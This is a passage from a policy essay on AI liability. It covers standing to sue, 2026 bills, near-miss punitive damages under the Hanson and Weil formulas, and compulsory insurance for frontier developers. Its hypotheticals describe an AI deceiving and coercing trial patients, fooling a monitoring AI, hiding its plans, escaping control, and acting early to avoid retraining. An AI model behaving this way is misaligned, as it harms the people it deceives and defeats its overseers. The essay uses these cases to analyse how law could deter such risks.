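A more radical fix would let everyone a developer endangers sue before any harm occurs. The Supreme Court largely ruled this out in federal courts with *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A credit agency had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists. The court held that the 6,332 whose files had not gone to any lender or other outsider could not sue for damages, because a risk of future harm was not enough. State courts set their own rules on who can sue.

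| Harm | Main obstacle | Legal repair | Does an advance charge get round it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No claimant and no court | Court order beforehand | Yes |
| Collapse of the courts | No court | Court order beforehand | Yes |
| Small losses to millions | Cost of suing | Class action or suit by the state | Yes, but a lawsuit may be enough |
| Election interference | No legal claim, and weak proof of cause | Suit by the state under a new law | Only with a credible price and estimate |
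| Speeding up a race | Bar on remote causes, and weak proof | None that supplies the proof | Only if someone can estimate the added risk |
| Harm to people not yet born | No claimant yet | Suit by the state, or damages paid to it | Yes |
| Harm by a government | Immunity | Waiver of immunity, with little effect | Only for private suppliers |

### Bills that would change who can sue

The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that making creators liable was the best way to guarantee safety. But Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that legal experts doubt current law is strong enough. Courts have few precedents on how careful a developer must be or how to divide the blame between developer and user. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Trump's AI liability push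 leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main federal hacking law also requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts alone.

Several proposals would expand who can sue and on what grounds. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by AI agents, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Under their proposal, a form of negligence rule, developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would instead impose strict liability and make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The AI LEAD Act would let individuals, classes, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney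 General bring claims, and would leave stronger state protections in place.

Some states may change their liability law first. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argues that victims can't prove negligence when the developer holds the evidence. Strict liability would remove the need to prove negligence, but nobody could sue after extinction, and a developer still couldn't pay damages that exceed its assets.

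Other proposals would or might limit claims. According to NBC News, Senator Cynthia Lummis's bill would protect developers from some civil suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools, unless the developer was reckless. Senate leaders were also negotiating a bill that would give developers a duty to design against catastrophic risks and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). They had published no text by mid-September. Tort law is mostly state law, so a broad override could remove claims that victims have today. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes a House draft that would override some state AI laws for three years but expressly preserve common-law and product liability claims.

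Bills that don't pass lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing their own proposals on AI liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

Anthropic has asked Congress for protection from some court orders. Its draft federal bill, which leaked in October 2026, would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The Commerce Department could still ask a federal court to block a model, but the court would have to weigh how blocking it would harm the developer, its users and the public. The model would also have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's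 *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

These provisions concern court orders, not damages. A court order issued beforehand is the only legal remedy that could work against extinction, so the draft would weaken the courts in cases where damages are useless. After criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language overriding state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

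## Charging near misses through punitive damages

A developer that could never pay for a catastrophe can still pay for smaller accidents. If the same faults cause both, a court could add the unpaid cost of the catastrophe to the damages for a near miss. The idea adapts an older economic theory about injurers who avoid payment.

### From undetected harms to unpaid catastrophes

A factory that investigators catch one time in four should pay four times the harm when they do catch it. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) build their theory in *Punitive Damages* on this reasoning, and argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. They also mention a separate reason for punitive damages, which is to take away the gains people make from malicious acts.

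Increasing the damages for the catastrophe would not make a developer pay more once they exceed its assets. If victims of a $1 trillion disaster were able to sue only half the time, damages under the theory would be $2 trillion, but a developer with $100 billion would still pay $100 billion. After extinction nobody could sue, so no multiplier would help. The extra damages therefore have to be charged for a different accident, one that the developer can afford to pay for. Precautions against that accident should also tend to prevent the catastrophe, or the charge will encourage the wrong precautions.

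### Hanson's fixed formula

Robin Hanson designed his extra damages for one particular catastrophe, known as "foom", in which an AI system rapidly improves itself, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. So many unusual things must happen together in this scenario that Hanson expects many more cases in which only some of them happen. An AI might try to hide its plans and fail, for example. Hanson (2023), in *Foom Liability*, proposes strict liability for such cases, with damages of

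*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*<sup>*N*</sup>

Here *D* is the damages owed and *H* is the harm to the victims. *M* is an amount of money greater than zero and *F* is a multiplier greater than one, and policymakers would choose both. *N* is the number of the following conditions that helped cause the harm:

- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
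- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values had changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole other people's property

Suppose *M* is $10 million and *F* is 3. An AI agent that does $10 million of harm by deceiving people meets two conditions, so its owner owes $180 million. The owner would owe $1.62 billion if the agent met four conditions and $131 billion if it met all eight.

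Hanson wanted a rule that people could accept whatever they thought of the danger. If foom is very unlikely, accidents that resemble it should be rare, and developers will pay little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more worried about foom than Hanson, said he could see the rule helping if it applied worldwide. But the formula includes neither the probability of a catastrophe nor its size, so developers will expect to pay the right amount only if policymakers happen to choose suitable values of *M* and *F*.

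### Weil's formula

Weil tries to charge for the risk directly. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he gives each plaintiff punitive damages of

*S* = *N* × (*C*<sub>P</sub> / *C*<sub>T</sub>) × (*E*<sub>P</sub> / *E*<sub>A</sub>)

- *S* is the plaintiff's punitive damages.
- *N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, as it stood when the developer trained or deployed the system. It has nothing to do with Hanson's *N*.
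- *C*<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- *C*<sub>T</sub> is the total expected harm from the system that is small enough to compensate.
- *E*<sub>P</sub> is an elasticity, which measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk.
- *E*<sub>A</sub> is the average of that elasticity over all the compensable harms.

If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If the same precautions reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10 percent, the elasticity is 0.2.

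Suppose a system does $8 million of harm by deceiving people and $2 million through billing errors. The elasticity is 1 for precautions against the deception and 0 for precautions against the errors, so the average, weighted by harm, is 0.8. The formula then gives all of *N* to the people the system deceived and none to those it overcharged.

The elasticities affect only how much each plaintiff receives, not the total. If every injury had an elasticity of 0.2, meaning a weak connection to the catastrophe, the ratio would be 1 and the plaintiffs together would still receive all of *N*.

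*N* is the hardest number to estimate. Weil suggests using evaluations, which are tests of the AI model. For each pathway by which a catastrophe might happen, evaluators would estimate the chance that the model could cause it and the chance that it would do so if it could. If the first chance is 10 percent and the second is 1 percent, the risk is 1 in 1,000. If the loss would be $1 trillion, that pathway adds $1 billion to *N*. The sum of all the pathways is a minimum, since evaluators will not think of every one.

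### The clinical trial

Weil's main example is an AI system that recruits patients for a trial of a dangerous new drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and it fools a second AI that was supposed to monitor it. The drug makes the patients ill, and they sue. The system has shown that it will deceive people to reach a goal, and its developer could not have been confident that it would do so only in a drug trial.

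In Weil's numerical example, 100 patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each patient receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

Hanson's formula gives a less definite answer. The AI clearly acted as an agent and deceived people, which meets two of the formula's conditions. Lawyers could argue about whether it had a wide range of abilities, and about whether its owner was negligent in relying on a monitor that the AI could fool. With the same *M* and *F* as before, the award could be anything from $180 million to $1.62 billion, depending on whether those last two conditions are met.

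Weil raises this difficulty himself. He told AXRP that Hanson wanted a formula to limit judges' and juries' discretion, but that many of the conditions are matters of degree, with no obvious reason to weight them equally. Weil would rather have a jury hear experts from both sides and roughly estimate the right quantity.

Hanson's aim has some merit. According to Cooter, in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, juries need precise instructions to make consistent punitive awards. Weil agrees that a formula with easily estimated inputs would be valuable. A legislature could require juries to use such a formula, but nobody has yet produced one that also tracks the risk.

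### Correcting for the chance of a near miss

Weil's $2 billion award is the right size only if the developer was certain to face it. If the system had only a 10 percent chance of causing an accident like the one in the trial, the developer would have expected to pay $200 million for a risk that imposed $2 billion of expected harm. For the expected payment to match the expected harm, the award would have to be $20 billion, or $200 million for each patient.

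Whether the formula produces the larger award depends on the meaning of *C*<sub>T</sub>. Weil first defines it as the total *expected* compensable harm, but later writes that finding it is just a matter of estimating the harm the system has actually done. If *C*<sub>T</sub> is the actual harm of $10 million, each patient suffered 1 percent of it and receives $20 million. If it is the expected harm of $1 million, each patient's loss is 10 percent of the total, and the award rises to $200 million each.

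Weil's numerical example uses the actual harm. His stated aim, that developers should expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause, requires the expected harm. The total award should therefore be

award = uncovered expected harm / chance of a near miss

where the uncovered expected harm is the part that the developer doesn't already expect to pay for. This is the factory's multiplier again, with the chance of a near miss in place of the chance of getting caught.

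The correction requires the jury to estimate another probability, and hindsight is likely to distort the estimate. After an accident, people tend to think it was always likely. If the true chance of the accident was 10 percent and the jury put it at 20 percent, the jury would award only half as much as it should.

### When the developer can't pay the award

The hypothetical developer imposes $1 billion of expected harm and already expects to pay $100 million of it after a catastrophe. Punitive damages have to supply the other $900 million. If a near miss has a 1 percent chance of happening, the award must be $90 billion, which the developer can just afford. If the chance is 0.5 percent, the award must be $180 billion, more than it can pay.

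The table shows the developer's decisions, assuming the $200 million safeguard halves the chance of a near miss as well as the chance of a catastrophe. The system earns $600 million before safety spending, so society is best off if the developer doesn't deploy it.

| Chance of a near miss | Award needed | Expected payments without the safeguard | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $9 billion | $1 billion | It does not deploy |
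| 1% | $90 billion | $1 billion | It does not deploy |
| 0.5% | $180 billion | $600 million | It buys the safeguard and deploys |
| 0.1% | $900 billion | $200 million | It deploys without the safeguard |

The charge leads the developer to take enough care only if the chance of a near miss is at least 0.9 percent, nine times the chance of the catastrophe. Below that, the developer takes more care than under ordinary liability, but still too little.

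Weil has a similar rule of thumb. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest amount a developer could insure. He thinks ten near misses per catastrophe would be too few for the most extreme risks. Ten would be enough if a developer with $100 billion caused a $1 trillion loss, but far too few for extinction. At $10 million a life, 8 billion deaths would be a loss of $80,000 trillion. A one in a million chance of that is an expected loss of $80 billion, so the same developer could pay the award only if a near miss was at least 80 percent likely.

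Current law might not count most of that loss, because damages for a death leave out what life was worth to the person who died. Extinction would also leave no relatives to compensate, so Weil pointed out on AXRP that a strictly logical court could value a quick and painless extinction at nothing. He doubts that any court would do so, but would like legislatures to change the rule.

Jury errors also matter more when awards are close to the most a developer can pay. Weil argues that juries can be inaccurate as long as they aren't biased, because developers respond to the average award they expect. But suppose a developer can pay at most $100 billion, the right award is $90 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $30 billion or $150 billion. Although the average award is correct, the developer would pay either $30 billion or $100 billion, an average of $65 billion. Some states, including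 California and New York, forbid insurers to pay punitive damages, so a developer may have less money for these awards than for ordinary ones.

Unlike a catastrophe, a near miss would leave most of a valuable company's business intact, so the company could sell new shares to pay the award. A company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was when it went public, could probably raise $180 billion this way. For such companies, punitive damages could reach considerably rarer near misses than the table suggests.

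### Catastrophes without a warning

The larger worry is that the most dangerous systems might cause no near misses. A very capable AI might behave well until nobody could stop it from doing enormous damage. Its developer would then have no reason to fear a lawsuit over a smaller accident.

Weil replies on AXRP that it is enough for each dangerous system to have a high probability of causing an accident before it causes a catastrophe, even if few accidents happen overall. If the law is clear in advance, developers who expect an award could even become so careful that no near miss ever happens. Weil also describes several ways in which a dangerous system might reveal itself early. It might have a narrow goal, such as finishing a drug trial, and so have no reason to avoid getting caught afterwards. It might try to take control and fail, harming some people along the way. Or it might act too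 soon because its developer could retrain it if it waited.

These are good reasons to expect some near misses, but they don't show how many there will be for each catastrophe, and the size of the award depends on that ratio. The ratio may also fall as systems improve, since a more capable AI should be better at hiding. Weil concedes that if developers become confident that near misses are unlikely, they may take too much risk, and other policies may be necessary. He mentions, for example, approval before release, similar to how the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

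### Near misses that hurt nobody

Some near misses reveal a danger but injure no one. For example, an AI agent might submit malicious code to a software project, and the project's maintainer might notice and reject it. Under Weil's formula, a person with no compensatory damages receives no punitive damages, however alarming the incident. Hanson's formula would still produce a charge, because *M* is greater than zero, but somebody would need a legal claim to collect it.

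Harmless near misses therefore make the other awards larger. If the hypothetical developer has a 4 percent chance of a near miss, but only one in four near misses injures somebody who sues, the chance of an award is 1 percent and the award must be $90 billion instead of $22.5 billion. A legislature could avoid this by letting the state collect a penalty for harmless near misses too. Developers would then have a reason to hide incidents that no victim would report, so the state would also need a way to detect them.

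### Preventing the small harms but not the large ones

A developer could also try to avoid punitive damages by preventing only the accidents that lead to lawsuits. The company in the clinical trial might hire people to check every consent form. The checks would prevent that scandal, but the AI would be just as likely to deceive people elsewhere.

Weil says his formula removes the reward for this. Measures that reduce small harms without reducing *N* would save the developer some compensatory damages but wouldn't lower its expected punitive damages, unless they eliminated the small harms altogether. He is right if *C*<sub>T</sub> is the expected harm. Suppose the hypothetical developer halves the chance of a near miss from 10 percent to 5 percent and leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged. The award doubles from $9 billion to $18 billion, so the developer still expects to pay $900 million.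 If *C*<sub>T</sub> is the actual harm, the award doesn't change, so the developer's expected punitive damages fall by half.

Even the correct version fails when the award is already close to the most the developer can pay. Suppose the developer halves the chance of a near miss from 1 percent to 0.5 percent by hiding the system's symptoms, leaving it just as dangerous. The award should double to $180 billion, but the developer can pay only $100 billion, so its expected payment falls from $900 million to $500 million. It would therefore gain by spending $300 million to hide the symptoms. Afterward, it would have less reason to make the system safer, because halving the risk of catastrophe would save it only $100 million, down from $500 million.

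Liability can also discourage developers from looking for risks. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a developer's own safety tests can give plaintiffs evidence that it knew about a risk, which exposes it to punitive damages. Weil's standard reduces this problem, since the jury would consider what the developer should have known as well as what it did know. But a damning test result would still make it easier to prove that the developer knew, so developers would still have some incentive not to test.

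### The malice requirement

American courts would not currently award punitive damages in most of these cases. The usual rule, as Ramakrishnan quotes it, requires outrageous conduct that results from an "evil motive" or "reckless indifference to the rights of others". Ordinary carelessness doesn't meet that standard, and a developer held strictly liable despite taking reasonable care would be even further from meeting it.

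The economic theory doesn't support requiring egregious behaviour, because a careful injurer can escape payment just as easily as a malicious one. Calandrillo (2012) therefore argues that courts should award punitive damages even without it if the defendant has escaped liability before. But many judges and scholars think punitive damages should express society's disapproval, and for that purpose the defendant's state of mind matters. Weil told AXRP that courts had not followed Polinsky and Shavell's advice and probably wouldn't follow his.

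Some AI developers might meet the existing test for punitive damages. Ramakrishnan argues that a company would invite such damages if it defended releasing a dangerous model by saying it had no way to reduce the risk, since this would suggest that it knew of the danger and released the model anyway. The risk would still have to be substantial, and a plaintiff might struggle to show that a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster amounted to recklessness, especially if the developer had spent heavily on safety.

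State legislatures could abolish the requirement in AI cases without changing the rest of tort law, which would be harder for judges to do. Weil admits that when legislatures change tort law, they almost always make lawsuits harder. He hopes AI will be an exception if lawmakers become worried enough to consider banning or pausing the most powerful systems, because making developers pay for risk would then look moderate by comparison.

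### Constitutional limits on the size of awards

A statute would not remove the constitutional problem. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from taking property without due process of law, and the Supreme Court has held that very large punitive awards can violate this rule.

The leading case is *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003). State Farm had refused to settle claims against one of its customers, told him his assets were safe and then lost at trial. The customer and his wife won $1 million in compensatory damages and $145 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court struck down the punitive award. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compared with the actual or potential harm to the plaintiff, and what civil penalties the law imposed for similar conduct. It added that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory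 damages would be constitutional.

Weil's awards are far larger than that. The $2 billion in the clinical trial is 200 times the compensatory damages, and the corrected $20 billion is 2,000 times. At a ratio of nine to one, the $10 million of harm would support only $90 million in punitive damages. A court could award the $90 billion needed against the hypothetical developer only if the near miss did at least $10 billion of harm.

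The economic argument also carried little weight in the decision. Utah's highest court had defended the $145 million partly on the ground that State Farm's secretive conduct would be punished in at most one case in 50,000. Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier would have made the damages $50 billion. The Supreme Court found that Utah's reasons had nothing to do with whether the award was reasonable or proportionate to the harm.

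An earlier case is more helpful to Weil. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), an oil company invented a dispute over drilling rights to force down the royalties it owed. The actual damages were only $19,000, the cost of defending the lawsuit, but the Supreme Court upheld a punitive award of $10 million, about 526 times as much. The main opinion relied partly on the millions the victims could have lost if the scheme had worked. A plaintiff in a near miss could likewise argue that the court should consider the harm that might have happened.

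The comparison is weak because TXO had acted in bad faith and the potential loss would have fallen on the people who sued, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who are not part of the lawsuit. In *State Farm* the Court said that judges may not decide other people's hypothetical claims when setting punitive damages, and in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) it ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case.

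Weil thinks legislation might help because the constitutional limit is partly meant to give defendants fair notice of the penalty. A statute that set out the formula before anyone deployed a system would provide that notice. Calling the charge a civil penalty and paying it to the government would be safer still, since the limits on punitive damages would then be less directly relevant.

Who receives the money also matters because a patient with a $100,000 injury who stood to gain $200 million would have a strong incentive to exaggerate the danger or invent a claim. Weil would have legislatures send part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, and Hanson would spread most of the extra money widely.

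### Trout's objections

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) gives four reasons to prefer a charge in advance to punitive damages. Using punitive damages this way would be unprecedented, might violate due process and would require a change affecting all of tort law. Harms that reliably accompany uninsurable risks might be hard to find. Courts would estimate the connection between those harms and the risks inconsistently and without using all available information. And the threat of punitive damages would give developers such an indirect and unreliable signal that they might prefer to invest in lawyers.

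A statute limited to AI would answer part of the first objection, but the constitutional limits would remain. Trout's doubt about finding suitable harms is more serious, because no change in the law can create near misses. The complaint about poor estimates applies to any method of charging for catastrophic risk, including Trout's own, but if a developer faces only one large case, there are no other verdicts to offset a jury's error.

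A developer may gain more by spending on lawyers than on safeguards, because it pays for a legal defence only after an accident. Suppose a near miss has a 1 percent chance of happening and would lead to a $90 billion award. In expectation, a $200 million legal team would cost only $2 million and, if it won half the time, would save $450 million. The safeguard would save $500 million in expectation, but the developer would have to pay its full $200 million cost whether or not the near miss happened.

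The developer can both hire the lawyers and buy the safeguard. If the lawyers win half their cases, the safeguard is still worth $275 million to the developer, which buys it. If they win three in four, the safeguard is worth only about $160 million, and the developer doesn't buy it. Courts could compensate by raising the awards in the cases that plaintiffs win, but a developer with $100 billion has almost nothing left to pay beyond the original $90 billion.

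## Requiring insurance before deployment

A court cannot collect more in punitive damages than a developer has. Compulsory liability insurance eases that limit by adding an insurer's money to the developer's own. It also makes the developer pay a premium before anyone knows whether a disaster will happen. A legislature could forbid developers to deploy frontier systems without insurance, as nearly every American state forbids people to drive without it. The legislature would have to decide who must insure, for how much and against what, and what happens if no insurer will sell the coverage.

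### How a premium restores the incentive

The hypothetical developer can pay $100 billion towards a $1 trillion loss. Suppose the law requires it to buy another $300 billion of cover, so that it can pay $400 billion in total. An insurer that charged only its expected loss would set the premium at $300 million, since it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying out the full $300 billion. If the developer installs the $200 million safeguard, that chance halves and the premium falls by $150 million. The developer's expected loss of its own money also falls by $50 million. Together these savings equal the price of the safeguard, so the developer becomes willing to buy it once it can pay $400 billion.

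With $900 billion of cover, the safeguard would save the developer $500 million, as much as it saves society. But the developer would drop the system, because the safeguard, the premium and the developer's own expected losses would cost $700 million and the system earns only $600 million. Dropping the system is also the right result for society.

For smaller disasters, it also matters whether the insurer or the developer pays first. Suppose an accident does $50 billion of damage. If the insurer pays first, the developer loses nothing except through higher premiums later, whereas if the developer pays first, it loses the whole $50 billion. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), Weil would prefer insurance that pays only after a company has used up its own assets, because this keeps all of the company's money at stake.

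### Insurers that can't observe care

An insurer can offer a developer a lower premium for adopting a safeguard only if it knows about the safeguard. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance as Solutions to the Judgment-Proof Problem* (2005), Shavell showed that compulsory insurance covering the full harm leads injurers to take proper care if insurers can observe that care and set premiums accordingly. If insurers can't, injurers may take less care than they would without insurance, and requiring them to hold a minimum amount of capital may work better.

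Suppose the insurer charges the hypothetical developer $300 million however careful the developer is. The safeguard again saves the developer only $50 million, the expected loss on its own assets, so the developer doesn't buy it. If the policy also protected those assets, the safeguard would save the developer nothing, and the developer would refuse even the $40 million safeguard that it would buy without insurance.

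A flat premium can still stop dangerous deployments, but also worthwhile ones. If full cover cost $1 billion regardless of safeguards, the developer would not deploy a system that earned $600 million. It would also not deploy one that earned $900 million, even though that system would leave society $200 million better off with the safeguard.

Most insurers would know only some of a developer's precautions. With $900 billion of cover, a fully informed insurer would take $450 million off the premium for the safeguard, and the developer needs at least $150 million off to buy it. The insurer therefore has to credit the safeguard with at least a third of its true effect. With only $300 billion of cover, the insurer has to credit the full effect.

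An insurer can also refuse to sell coverage unless the developer takes certain precautions. Trout notes that cyber insurers, for example, often require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). To impose such a condition, an insurer needs to know that a safeguard is worth having, but not exactly how much it reduces the risk.

Insurers currently can't see which AI models a customer runs or whether the controls it describes exist, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS. It recommends that governments license independent organisations to check. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that these organisations would lose no money if they were wrong, and prefers compulsory insurance because insurers would. Car insurers, for example,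 fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. But car insurers learn from a constant flow of claims, whereas an insurer of frontier developers could misjudge the risk of catastrophe for decades before a claim exposed the mistake.

### When insurers make an industry safer

Insurance gives companies less reason to be careful, because someone else pays for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout finds that insurers can still make an industry safer overall by preventing accidents, but only under two conditions. Companies must already be taking too little care for some other reason, since insurance can't improve on incentives that are already right. Insurers must also find it profitable to prevent harm, instead of just charging for the risk or fighting claims in court.

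Insurers have the most reason to invest in prevention when a few large customers hold large policies against rare disasters. An insurer with thousands of small policies can wait for claims and adjust its prices, but waiting is too risky when it might owe billions for one accident. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurers that covers American reactors, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and sets each plant's premium partly by what the inspectors find. Trout also cites research finding that insurance against small, frequent releases of pollution sometimes made polluters more careless, while insurance against rare disasters such as oil spills seems to have made companies more careful.

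Insurers prevent less harm when the damage takes decades to appear, as it did with asbestos, or when criminals cause it. They also prevent less when the law is vague, because lawyers may then reduce claims more cheaply than safeguards do. Some cyber insurers, for example, have had lawyers manage breach responses in ways that keep damaging findings secret. Trout therefore favours clear, strict liability.

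Trout concludes that insurance could make frontier AI considerably safer, but only against catastrophes that harm people other than the developer's customers. Developers already have a reason to prevent ordinary product failures, because they lose customers over them. They are less likely to guard against catastrophes because they are racing for market share, their founders tend to be overconfident, and rivals can copy safety research that one company has paid for. Trout doubts that developers would buy enough insurance voluntarily, so he recommends requiring it by law.

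Trout does not think the judgment-proof problem is the main reason to require insurance, although he did in earlier work. He estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, which is small next to what the largest developers own. He took Anthropic to be worth about $60 billion when he wrote, and it now has about $200 billion in cash, which strengthens his point. For the hypothetical developer, $20 billion of fairly priced cover would raise the value of the safeguard only from $50 million to $60 million. The case for compulsory insurance therefore rests mainly on what insurers would inspect and require.

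Trout has a commercial interest in the question because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up. According to a note in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026), a short version of the argument, he finished the research before joining AIUC, and the company did not fund it.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more sceptical. Judging by the record of cyber insurance, they expect insurers to struggle to price a particular AI company's risk, and to rely on things that are easy to check, such as its size and the industries that use its products. Trout accepts that this is a serious difficulty, but replies that a government agency would face it too, and that even a crude premium would discourage companies from deploying systems too quickly.

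### Who should have to insure

Trout would require only the few companies that build the most advanced models to carry insurance. If every business that used AI had to insure, insurers would sell standard policies and spend little on checking any one customer. Businesses that use AI can also do less than developers to prevent a catastrophe. But these businesses already bear some of the risk, because AI companies' contracts often limit their liability to customers, as CSIS points out.

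Large companies could get around the requirement by insuring themselves through a captive, an insurance company whose only customer is its parent. Many already own one. A captive would bring in no outside money and no outside inspector with a reason to be strict. Trout would therefore not let captives meet the requirement, and would accept only insurers with a high rating for financial strength. If smaller developers also had to insure, the amount of coverage required could depend on their level of activity.

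### How much cover insurers can sell

According to Trout, the largest accident policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear plants, are worth a few billion dollars. His limit of $20 billion applies to companies that combine several policies. In 2024 Weil put the largest policies at about $10 billion. The most recent estimate, in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), is that a disaster costing tens of billions would strain private insurers and that anything much larger would be almost uninsurable.

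The $300 billion that the hypothetical developer needs is far above this range. American property and casualty insurers, which cover damage and liability of every kind, together have about $1.1 trillion of surplus capital. A single $300 billion policy would put more than a quarter of it at risk.

Insurers sell far less cover than this for AI. CSIS reports that specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and that OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover. At a fair price, $300 million of cover would add $150,000 to the value of the hypothetical developer's safeguard.

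Trout suggests requiring each developer to carry about $2 billion or more of insurance. Insurers told him they might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover at 6 to 10 percent of the amount insured. Cyber insurance, by comparison, usually costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent. Trout expects the market for catastrophe cover to fail much above $500 million.

Such high prices could make even a small policy effective at encouraging safeguards. At 6 to 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. If a safeguard halved the risk of every disaster large enough to trigger the policy, and the insurer halved the premium in return, the developer would save $60 million to $100 million a year. But if the safeguard halved only a 1 in 1,000 risk of a $1 trillion disaster, the insurer's expected payout would fall by $1 million, because the policy never pays more than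 $2 billion. The insurer would have no reason to offer a larger discount than that.

A requirement of this size therefore works only if the precautions that prevent multi-billion-dollar disasters also prevent much larger ones. Trout expects such a link, as Weil does with near misses. The link is plausible for an AI that escapes its developer's control, because the same fault could cause a little damage or a great deal. It is less plausible for engineered pandemics, where a safeguard against ordinary cyberattacks would not help.

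### Which losses insurers will cover

Insurers are trying to exclude the losses that the requirement is meant to cover. Existing policies almost always exclude war, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure, according to Trout. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policies for American insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI in general liability insurance, according to the law firm Fenwick. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the companies that asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. By April, regulators had approved more than 80 percent of such requests. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026.

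Trout proposes listing the catastrophes that a policy must cover, including attacks with biological or chemical weapons, infrastructure failures and breakdowns caused by large numbers of AI agents. Without such a list, a developer could comply with the law and still have no cover for the disasters that matter most.

Insurers are reluctant because they prefer to cover many similar, independent risks. If a million houses each have a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of a fire that does $300,000 of damage, the insurer can expect about 1,000 fires a year and will almost always see between 900 and 1,100. Premiums of a little over $300 million a year will therefore nearly always cover the claims. If ten AI developers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of a $300 billion claim, fair premiums total $3 billion a year. The insurer would pay nothing in about 99 years out of 100, but a single claim would equal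 100 years of premiums.

The developers' risks may not be independent. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business uses, so, as Trout and colleagues warn, one flaw could harm thousands of insured businesses at once. Rival developers also use similar methods, so they may make the same mistake. Spreading the risk over more policies would then do little to protect the insurer.

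Insurers also want to be able to calculate the chance of a loss, usually from past claims. There are no past claims from AI catastrophes, and claims for smaller AI losses soon go out of date. The length of the tasks that AI agents can finish alone doubles about every four months, according to Trout and colleagues, so last year's claims involve much weaker systems.

An insurable loss should also be accidental and have a clear time, place, cause and size. A terrorist's use of a model is deliberate, and insurers have struggled to control this sort of crime in cyber insurance. If several AI agents interact to crash a market, insurers may disagree about whose customer was responsible. An insurer that fears all these problems will charge so much that few customers want the policy. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment that applied the industry's usual nine-part test to generative AI. The technology failed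 the criteria on the largest possible loss, how often losses occur and how much insurers know about their customers, and it strained most of the others.

A risk can be novel and still insurable. Trout finds that insurers have generally done well with rare disasters they had thought about in advance. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, while business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Insurers also failed to price large terrorist attacks before September 11, 2001, and withdrew cover afterwards.

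The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) argues that the government should do the same for the worst AI risks. This would improve estimates for disasters that people can already imagine, but it would not give insurers the money to pay for the resulting losses.

### If no insurer will sell

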